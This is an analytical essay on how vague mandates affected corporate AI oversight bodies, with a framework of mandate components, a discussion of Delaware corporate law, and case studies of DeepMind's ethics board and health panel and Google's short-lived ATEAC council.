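# How ambiguous mandates shaped the failures of corporate AI oversight bodies

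## What an oversight body's mandate contains

Since 2014 several AI companies have set up bodies to check their own decisions about the technology, under names such as ethics board, advisory council, safety committee and trust. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines such a board broadly, as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Seven of these bodies have enough of a public record to compare: the ethics board of DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory; Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC); the AI Ethics Board of Axon, which makes Tasers; the Oversight Board of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; OpenAI's later Safety and Security Committee (SSC); and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

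Several of the seven bodies broke down, possibly because nobody had settled what they could decide. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, blamed the collapse of Google's council partly on this kind of vagueness, but also on its few scheduled meetings and unpaid members. A less charitable explanation is that some companies would have ignored any body that got in their way, however carefully its terms were drafted. Telling these explanations apart requires examining the terms themselves.

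### The five parts

An oversight body's mandate is the written or understood terms that set what it may examine, what it may decide, what standard it applies, what information it can get and how it can enforce its decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, signed when the company reorganised, contains all five parts. Its terms on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, illustrate them.

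A mandate's scope determines which matters the body is responsible for. The SSC's scope is OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, so the price of a ChatGPT subscription is clearly outside it.

Power is what the body can do about the matters in its scope: advise, delay, approve, veto, or appoint and dismiss people. The SSC can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. An advisory body has the least power, because the company is free to ignore its conclusions. An approval right is much stronger, because the company may not act until the body agrees.

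The standard is the test the body applies, including whose interests count. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors and Safety and Security Committee members may consider only the organisation's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Without a standard, two members can agree on every result in a test report and still vote differently.

A mandate covers what information the body sees and when. The SSC's chair may observe every meeting of the company's board and receives the information that directors regularly receive. Bodies outside a company usually get much less. Schuett and colleagues point out that these bodies depend on public information and whatever the company decides to share, and that a company can delay a document or bury important information in a long one.

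Enforcement is what happens if the company ignores the body. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If no court can enforce a mandate, members can still publish their objections or threaten to resign, and employees or shareholders sometimes support them. These methods can work, but they depend on people outside the body caring about the dispute.

### Risk decisions and strategy decisions

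A risk decision is about whether a system or product is safe or acceptable enough to build, use or release. A strategy decision is about products, markets, money, partners or leadership. An oversight body is usually meant to handle risk, while management and the directors keep strategy. This division works well enough for some decisions, such as whether a filter blocks enough requests for weapon recipes (risk) or where to open the next sales office (strategy).

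Releasing an AI model is both a safety decision and a commercial one. It exposes the public to whatever the model can do and lets the company start earning from it, so a body that delays a release for safety reasons also delays the revenue. Commercial decisions affect safety too. Schuett and colleagues list commercialisation, partnerships and fundraising among the strategic matters on which an ethics board might advise because each can affect risk, since commercial pressure can lead a company to cut corners on safety and new investors can gradually pull it towards profit. They also recall that, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, a change prompted by a competitor's product.

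A company can define an oversight body's scope by subject ("safety", "ethics") or by event ("every public release of a new model"). Defining it by event leaves less to argue about, since people can disagree about which subject a decision falls under. But it also gives the body a say in strategy, which companies may not want it to have. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose boards with binding powers for roughly this reason.

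### One release under three mandates

In a hypothetical case, a company has a model ready to release, and a rival will launch in ten days. The company's rules bar it from releasing a model that gives a novice working help with a cyberattack in more than 5% of trials. Outside testers ran 50 trials and counted four successes, or 8%. The company's staff regraded the same results, decided that three of the four attacks would not have worked, and arrived at 2%. With so few trials, the true rate could be above or below the limit whichever count is right. The oversight body wants a larger test, which would take four weeks.

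Suppose first that the body's mandate is to "advise on ethical questions". Management may well see a dispute over grading as technical and never mention it to the body. If the members hear of it, they write a memo recommending delay, the chief executive reads it, and the company still releases the model before its rival's. No one has breached the mandate, and members who object can say so in public or leave.

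A mandate to "review safety" plainly covers the tests, but it is much less clear what the company must do while the review goes on. The members think the review ends when they are satisfied. Management thinks it ends when the members have given their opinion, and that launching weeks after a rival is a strategy decision outside the body's remit. The wording supports both readings. A disagreement about whether the true figure is 2% or 8% has become one about who decides, with ten days to settle it and management in control of the launch.

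An approval right over release changes the default, because management has to persuade the body or wait. But it only settles who has the power to decide. If nobody has written down a standard, the members may disagree about whether a rival's launch should count at all. It could count if the rival's model is more dangerous and an early release would draw users away from it. If only the regraded figure reaches the members, they may approve a release they would otherwise have stopped. The chief executive might also release the model without approval. Schuett and colleagues note that where the approval right rests on a contract, the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking it, which would come after the model is out.

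A weak mandate is not the same as an unclear one. A mandate to advise is vague about scope, but it clearly leaves the company free to ignore the advice. A mandate to review safety doesn't specify whether the company must act on the body's findings. When a company ignores advice it had no duty to follow, that is evidence of a weak mandate, but on its own it is little evidence that ambiguity caused the failure.

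### The company law behind the cases

How far an oversight body can bind a company depends partly on company law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware's. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code (*Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*), the board of directors manages the company or directs its management, except where the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. So a council that a company announces in a blog post has none of the board's legal authority. To give outsiders real power, a company has to put it in the charter, promise it by contract, or let them choose directors. The board can also delegate its powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on it, and it has only the authority that the board's resolution or the bylaws grant.

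Stockholders elect directors for one-year terms unless the company staggers them, an arrangement that the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Roven v. Cotter* traces to the beginnings of the state's corporation law. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. However, a charter may give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class votes on removing them without cause. OpenAI's nonprofit holds such a class. The directors usually choose and dismiss the chief executive, so the power to appoint directors is large but indirect. In the invented case, a body with only that power would have no vote on the release, although it could later replace the people who had allowed it.

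Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the corporation or purpose they serve. In a conventional Delaware company, they may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A director who wants to hold back a model for the public's sake therefore needs a reason that also serves the stockholders, such as avoiding a scandal. Directors can often find such a reason, but it may seem weak when a rival is about to launch.

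The directors' duty to monitor risk, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, is weak. Directors breach it if they never set up a system for reporting risks, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it, and the claimant must show bad faith (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the board of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The court said directors must at least make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try" (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

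Courts look harder at risks that are "mission-critical" to a business but have not clearly defined which risks qualify, according to Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. They are also wary of second-guessing decisions about ordinary business risk. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses, the Court of Chancery held that directors who have not acted in bad faith are not personally liable for failing to monitor business risk, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*. A company may take such risks and suffer "even catastrophic losses" without that being evidence of misconduct, the court said (quoted in Wilson Sonsini, 2009).

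It isn't clear where a lawful but risky model release would fall. Safety could well be mission-critical for an AI company, but weighing test results against a launch date looks a lot like business judgement. Either way, the Caremark duty mostly concerns whether directors have a working system for hearing about risks, so the invented company could not use it to decide whether to wait four weeks.

Some AI companies have instead become public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* limits this duty. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares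 worth at least $2 million if that is less, can sue over the balancing. A director's decision meets the duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The Court of Chancery applied that protection on July 29, 2026, in its first ruling on PBC directors' duties. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court dismissed claims against directors who had negotiated a deal that would raise the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The case was about financing, but the court's reasoning would seem to protect both a board that delays a model's release for safety reasons and a board that weighs the same evidence and releases the model.

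Nonprofit control goes further, because a nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its mission and its beneficiaries, and if it controls a company, it can appoint and remove that company's directors. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Enforcement then depends largely on whether the attorney general decides to act.

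### Failure and holding up

An oversight body has failed if the company dissolves it, most of its members resign over the same dispute, the company or its backers get one of the body's decisions reversed, or the company makes a decision within the body's scope without involving it. It has held up if it made a decision against the company's wishes and the company obeyed. Survival alone isn't enough, because outsiders can't tell whether a body that has never opposed the company had nothing to object to or learned not to object.

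Both definitions have a weakness in practice. Mass resignations make the news, but a company that drops a release because a committee refused to approve it has little reason to tell anyone, so the public record probably undercounts the bodies that worked. Bypassing is also hard to establish, because a company has bypassed a body only if the decision was the body's to make. Where the body's scope is unclear, the two sides can disagree about whether there was a failure.

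## DeepMind's ethics board, health review panel and bid for independence, 2014–2021

DeepMind's ethics board is the oldest of the seven bodies and the hardest to judge, because neither DeepMind nor Google has published its terms or named its members. Google reportedly agreed to the board as part of the deal when it bought the London laboratory for $600 million in January 2014. Over the next seven years, DeepMind tried two other checks. It let an outside panel inspect its health business, and its founders asked Google for a separate legal structure. Google absorbed most of the health business and refused the separate structure.

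### The ethics board

The fullest public account of the board is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), which draws on interviews with 25 mostly anonymous sources. One of them said that the two companies signed a contract in the year before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drafted. Under its terms, the ethics board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Google could not take the technology over unilaterally. Another source said that DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, all sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

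If that account is right, the board's power went well beyond giving advice but covered very little. Suleyman said in 2017 that the board dealt with ethical questions about AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. So it apparently had no say over what DeepMind was building at the time, such as hospital software and algorithms for cooling Google's data centres. Its power would also depend on who decides whether a system counts as AGI. The founders could claim control of a valuable system early if the board decides, while Google could delay the decision indefinitely if the choice is its own.

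The agreement may well settle this, since a mandate can be secret without being vague. But secrecy makes the mandate harder to enforce. Employees and journalists can't protest a breach of terms they have never seen, which leaves enforcement to the parties to the contract. One of them is DeepMind, which would have to sue Google, its sole shareholder.

No decision by the board has become public. By 2021 it was uncertain whether the board still existed, and The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* said its nature, scope and membership had always been unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google bypassed the board or whether nothing within its scope ever came up.

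### The health panel

Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel in 2016 alongside a new division, DeepMind Health, which worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). He chose the panel's nine members, although none had worked with him before. They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) wrote in its first annual report that its members were unpaid and had signed no non-disclosure agreement. They had almost unrestricted access to the division's work, could speak to the press whenever they wished, and could hire outside experts without DeepMind's approval. DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 and agreed to raise it when they spent £59,315. Their only obligation was to publish a report every year. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments published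 by the Science Media Centre and urged other companies with sensitive data to copy it.

Suleyman had deliberately given the panel no rules, so members could choose what to investigate. Their powers, however, were clear enough. They could inspect, publish and recommend, but they could not stop DeepMind from doing anything.

The most contentious matter the panel examined happened before the panel existed. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, transferred five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to DeepMind. DeepMind used them to test Streams, a mobile app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. Streams ran on a standard NHS algorithm and involved no AI. The trust's original contract was with Google UK, but after press criticism in 2016 the trust and DeepMind replaced it.

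The panel hired a law firm, which concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, handling the records on the hospital's behalf, and that the Royal Free was therefore responsible for any breach of data protection law in the testing. The lawyers found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence, but thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data. A security firm chosen by the panel found 11 vulnerabilities in DeepMind's systems, ten of low severity and one of medium severity.

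The day before the panel published these findings, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law. The BBC's *Google NHS deal rebuked again by DeepMind panel* reported that the panel agreed the first deal was "illegal". The panel was milder in its written finding, where it criticised a "lack of clarity" in the first agreement and left the legality of the transfer to the regulator.

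DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers Annual Report 2017 DMH Response* (2017) conceded that the 2015 agreement should have been more specific about the project and the hospital's instructions. The company addressed the security problems and continued publishing its hospital contracts, as the panel had recommended. None of this required DeepMind to give up anything it badly wanted, so this is only modest evidence that the panel could change the company's behaviour.

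Mike Bracken, a member of the panel, resigned in December 2017 because he suspected that it was window-dressing, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied to Bracken's criticism that the freedom to speak openly made the panel a more radical form of governance than he had expected. Huppert had a point, because non-executive directors normally have to keep a company's secrets, although they also get to vote on its decisions.

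The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had no standard for its work until it set one out in its second report (2018). DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by 12 principles. Some covered privacy and security, but others called for reasonable profits and promoting competition, which are matters of business strategy. DeepMind also accepted the panel's proposal to pay members £6,157 a year and kept the final say over new appointments.

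The report's most important passage was about Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind. The panel wanted to know how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law would still apply, but many of DeepMind's commitments went further than the law, and the panel asked about these, "could this all be ended?" It recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments reliable even if its leaders changed or its owners overruled it. King (2018) replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that such "robust challenges make us better".

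That was in June 2018. On November 13 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, which had created its own health division five days earlier. The partner hospitals had only three days' notice, according to documents Hodson describes. Nobody has reported that the panel had any part in the decision.

Google and DeepMind had a reasonable business case for moving the Streams app to Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) wrote in *Scaling Streams with Google* that Google's scale and its new head of health, David Feinberg, would help the app reach millions of patients. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one. The Verge (2018) reported that DeepMind's medical research, including its work on eye disease and breast cancer, stayed at DeepMind.

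Critics thought DeepMind had broken its word. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Sam Smith of medConfidential, a British privacy group, told The Verge that the promise not to give data to Google had not covered Alphabet giving Google all of DeepMind Health. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, Julia Powles, a legal scholar at New York University, said the promise had always been meaningless without a contract behind it. Huppert, who had left the panel by then, was less worried because the hospitals still controlled the data.

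DeepMind argued that turning Streams into a Google service would not let Google use the records in its other products, and that hospital contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent. That answers the fear that Google would mine the records for advertising, but it is harder to reconcile with Suleyman's actual words, since Streams itself was about to become a Google product. The panel had already noticed that the wording was loose, and in 2018 it asked what DeepMind meant by saying that data would never be "connected" to Google services when a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud.

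Google was disbanding the panel by April 2019, the month it cancelled its external advisory council, ATEAC. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. The complaint about information fits poorly with the panel's published praise for DeepMind's openness. Some members may have been less satisfied than others, or access may have worsened later.

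Ambiguity explains little of this failure. The panel's scope was open-ended, but its members knew they could only inspect and publish, and they identified the danger from Alphabet five months before the transfer. They had no power over the strategic decision about which part of Alphabet should run Streams, even though it directly affected the privacy risks they were there to watch. DeepMind's promise to patients was much less clear than the panel's mandate, and the panel could not enforce that promise.

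Because the panel's warning was published, anyone could compare it with the transfer and decide whether Google had behaved badly. The ethics board reportedly held a far stronger power than the panel, over a far more important technology, but the public has no text of the agreement to check whether Google is complying with it.

### The talks with Google

The founders also wanted protection for DeepMind as a whole. In talks that lasted years, they proposed a nonprofit-like legal structure, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. Google would presumably have lost its power as owner to choose DeepMind's directors. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over and that Google had refused, according to The Verge's summary of Parmy Olson's reporting in the Wall Street Journal.

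Google told DeepMind that such a structure made no sense after all the money Google had invested, and DeepMind's accounts support the point. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million, and it lost £477 million in 2019. Google was also coming to depend on the technology. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI key to the company's future, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

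DeepMind's founders had some bargaining power. Hodson pointed out that many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would not want them to leave for Facebook or Apple. But DeepMind needed Google's money and computers, which a nonprofit charter would not have supplied. Even a legally independent DeepMind might have found it hard to refuse its main funder.

The extent of the founders' demands is a little odd if the 2014 agreement already protected AGI. The agreement may have covered too little, because Google could direct everything DeepMind did before AGI arrived, or the founders may have doubted it would hold. The public record doesn't settle which, but neither explanation suggests that they saw the ethics board as sufficient.

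DeepMind was gracious about the outcome in public, with a spokesperson saying that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its work. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

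### The councils inside Google

After the talks failed, oversight of DeepMind's work went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board, whose members were mostly senior Google executives. DeepMind also had an Institutional Review Committee of its own staff, which it consulted along with more than 30 outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. The experts considered a real risk question, whether the predictions could help someone cause biological harm. The case was still comparatively easy for the committee because DeepMind wanted to give the predictions away and no large product depended on the decision.

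Two internal councils have since taken on much of this work, mainly as advisers, judging by Google DeepMind's descriptions. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chairs, evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the AGI Safety Council, under Legg, analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) described the Responsibility and Safety Council as monitoring emerging risks and reviewing safety and ethics assessments.

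A third group, DeepMind's Launch Review forum, has a stronger role. It "approves model releases", according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), so its scope is defined by an event, the release of a model, rather than by subject. But it is an internal forum, and a company's leaders can usually replace or overrule their own employees. Above it is an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, who have the authority to stop a project but are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

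Google's change to its AI Principles in February 2025 exposed a limit of this arrangement. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drone footage, the company had promised not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The 2025 change removed that promise. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change and argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments should work together on systems that support national security. The new principles still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning red lines it had set for itself.

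There is no public account of either council approving or opposing the change. The Responsibility and Safety Council judges projects against the AI Principles, so when Google's leadership rewrote the principles, it also changed the standard that the council applies. Approval of a weapons project that the old list plainly ruled out would now depend on a judgement about benefits, risks and oversight. The council could keep the same scope and power but have grounds to reject fewer projects.

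The issue came back in 2026, when Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned after failing to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. This is Turner's account as retold in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, which adds that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nothing like this would happen. If so, the condition did not hold, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a contract or only an informal understanding without the text of the 2014 agreement. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that current and former employees also described a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts".

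Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive that August, so the change of leadership that the health panel had once asked about was no longer hypothetical. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind's mission of building AI responsibly "does not change" and that his main focus was delivering its plans for Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

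## Google's external advisory council, 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on March 26, 2019 and cancelled it on April 4, before it had ever met. By then, one of its eight members had declined to serve and more than 2,400 employees had called for the removal of another. Google had at least published the members' names and a short description of their task, which it has never done for DeepMind's ethics board.

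Google added the external council to a review system it already ran. The company had adopted its AI Principles in June 2018. That December, it described three levels of internal review: a team that made first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. By then, Google had completed more than 100 reviews and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition tool while it worked through technical and policy questions. Outside experts would "complement" this system. Google's outline of the process left the decision whether to pursue a project to the internal reviewers, or to the senior executives when a case might affect several products.

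### From announcement to cancellation

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, named the eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
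- De Kai, a language-technology researcher in Hong Kong and Berkeley
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

They would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions at the end.

Two of the appointments caused trouble almost at once. Gibbens's company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and Google appointed her less than a year after its own staff had forced it out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. James drew much more anger. Her think tank opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protection for LGBTQ people, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash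 Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Acquisti withdrew on March 30, writing only that the council was not "the right forum" for this work.

On April 1 a group of employees published a letter demanding that Google remove James. By that afternoon 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 employees, and James later put the total above 2,500. The signatories argued that her appointment endorsed her views and that AI does most harm to people who are already marginalised, citing systems that fail to recognise trans people and AI that strengthens police surveillance. The letter, which Gizmodo reprinted in full, made no other demand and did not mention the council's powers.

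The remaining members disagreed about what to do. The Register (2019) reported that Floridi had not known who the others would be and supported the campaign against James, but did not resign. He said Google had "misjudged" what representation meant. Bryson thought political diversity on the panel made sense. She said she did not believe Google wanted the members "just to have a poster on a wall" (O'Brien and Lerman, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, Associated Press).

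Google's closing statement said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that the company would start again and find other ways to get outside advice. Staff had asked Google to remove one member, but it dissolved the whole council. Bryson complained that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves", according to Business Insider. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) accused the company of giving in to a "rage mob". She rejected the charge of bigotry, recalled the abuse she had suffered as one of the black children who integrated a Virginia school in 1961, and regretted that the other members would never question her about her views.

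### What the members could have done

Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, described the council's task in one sentence. It would "consider some of Google's most complex challenges that arise under our AI Principles", such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Google (2019) released a four-page official document on the council the same day. One paragraph covers the council's purpose, and almost all the rest is biographies of the members.

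The scope was therefore a subject with two examples, and Google listed no decisions that it had to bring to the council. It was also unclear who would choose the topics. Walker told a conference that Google wanted to sit down with the members and "see what agenda they want to set", according to The Japan Times (2019). But Google had already planned for the members to spend a whole day at the first meeting "stress testing" a draft policy on face recognition, Bryson (2019) wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them that year. Google may have meant to set the first topic and leave the later ones to the members, but it did not explain this in either of its announcements.

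The limits of the council's power were much clearer. Members could advise, and Bryson wrote that nobody had ever intended them to have "executive control" of Google. The only standard was the AI Principles, which Google itself had called "intentionally high-level". Neither announcement gave members a right to see particular documents or question particular staff. Google had no duty to follow their advice, or even to reply to it. Vox, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), suggested that a better board would make specific recommendations in public and that Google would then explain whether it had followed them. That would have been a small concession, since Google could still have refused every recommendation.

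Google left details of the council's role unspecified, and outsiders and members alike disagreed about its purpose. AI Business (2019) described the council as an "independent watchdog" that would monitor Google's use of AI. A Vox article, excerpted by pbokelly (2019) in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, said Google was unlikely to use the council for internal guidance and would probably use it for PR. Among the members, Bryson insisted that it was not an ethics board. James linked her invitation to reports that Google suppressed conservative voices in its search results, and saw the invitation as a sign that the company wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly.

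The face recognition policy would have raised the problem of separating risk from strategy at the council's first meeting. Google was holding back a face recognition product, so a policy on acceptable uses would probably also have affected whether the company entered the market. Members might have advised Google to tighten a safeguard, which is fairly ordinary risk advice, or to stay out of the market. Google did not publish anything indicating whether it would have considered the second kind of advice part of the council's job.

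### The experts' diagnoses

After the cancellation, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected explanations and advice from about a dozen experts. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, wrote that ethics boards need to be publicly accountable and have "real oversight authority". She wanted companies to publish how they choose members and exactly what a board is responsible for, because otherwise the public can't tell whether the board guides the company's ethics or just approves its decisions.

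Richardson was asking for both clarity and power, but Google could have clarified the council's role by stating that it could only give advice. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, went further on power and wanted a board with authority to reject projects. The philosopher Evan Selinger also called for "clear and robust institutional powers", but thought the trouble began with the AI Principles, which were flexible enough that Google did not have to compromise its long-term growth.

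Other experts thought Google had mishandled the appointments. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at Cal Poly, pointed out that the council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with one lawyer. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, called it a huge mistake not to tell members who they would be working with. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products. She noted that Google had barely explained why it wanted the council or how it had picked the members, and thought that with more context "the ensuing discussion might have been different".

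Jake Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, came closest to distinguishing risk from strategy. In Metcalf's view, companies use "ethics" to mean both the daily work of finding and reducing harms, such as running a tool that detects bias, and judging whether those harms mean a company should abandon a whole product line. Metcalf wrote that companies are comfortable with the first but "terrified" of the second. If that is right, Google had a reason to leave the council's scope vague, because a precise scope would have required Google to say publicly whether the council could consider abandoning product lines.

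Technology writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any such panel's advice preventing a company from following market demand, however the company set the panel up. ATEAC never gave Google any advice, so it provides no evidence for or against his view.

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, used ATEAC as an example of a "symbolic" ethics office, one that a company advertises as promoting ethics but that does not change what the company does. In the organisational theory they use, a unit has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central to other units' work, so removing it would cause serious disruption. ATEAC's members were unpaid outsiders whose recommendations Google's developers could ignore, and Google removed them without any visible disruption. This test is a little unfair to a council that had not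 started work, although it is hard to see which of Google's operations would have depended on it a year later.

### Membership or mandate

The council never tried to decide anything, so it can't have collapsed in a dispute over what it was allowed to decide. If the vague mandate contributed, it did so by making people less willing to accept the eight members as proper advisers to Google. Staff had no defined task or past advice to assess, so they assessed the members and looked to those appointments for an explanation of what the council was for. Raicu's view that more context might have changed the discussion fits this account.

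A written standard might also have changed whom Google appointed. Gregory recommended basing a board's work on international human rights law and argued that this would rule out anyone with a record of discrimination. Google would then have had to reconsider James before announcing her, or explain why she met the standard. According to Bryson, Google wanted members who knew things it didn't, came from varied backgrounds, would speak bluntly, and could still listen and change their minds. It had not published these criteria, so anyone defending James had little to cite.

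The contrary view is that a council with these members would have failed under any mandate. Schuett and colleagues attribute its failure to resistance over disputed appointments. The Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* agrees that James's inclusion was the reason, but blames the staff for the failure. The employees' letter is good evidence for this view. The employees objected to Google endorsing James, and a seat on a purely advisory panel is still an endorsement. They had also dismissed one justification, that James brought "diversity of thought", as a misuse of the language of diversity.

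A clearer mandate could even have made the protest worse. If Google had announced that James would spend a day examining its face recognition policy, employees worried about systems that misidentify trans people would have had a more specific reason to object. Giving the council real power would have raised the stakes further. American senators fight bitterly over Supreme Court nominees even though the court's job is clear. An open agenda also doesn't always lead to a fight over members. DeepMind's health panel, for example, chose its own topics for two years without such a dispute.

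The contrary view seems to explain better why staff protested, but it explains less well why Google abandoned the whole council. Keeping the council meant more bad publicity, and Google could cancel it without delaying anything because no product or policy was waiting for its approval. But the council was easy to cancel mostly because it had so little power. A council with detailed written terms would have been almost as easy to drop if it could still only give advice.

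Politics may have influenced the choice of members. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google had picked James and Gibbens to appease its right-wing critics, and noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump around the time of the announcement. This is speculation, but James herself asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". If Google did choose advisers on risk partly to protect its political position, it was already mixing risk with strategy before the council had an agenda.

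The unusual power of Google's staff in 2019 may also have contributed to the council's end. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that nearly 5,000 employees signed the letter against Project Maven and 20,000 walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Pichai maintained that "we don't run the company by referendum", yet Google gave up the Maven contract within months of the protest and the council within three days of the letter opposing it. Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee who had helped organise the walkout and signed the letter against the council as co-director of AI Now, wrote that after the council ended, Google told her to abandon her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against her. According to Fortune (2026), employees had lost much of this leverage by 2026, when Google agreed to let the US military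 use its Gemini models. A council with the same eight members and the same vague mandate might well have survived a petition then.

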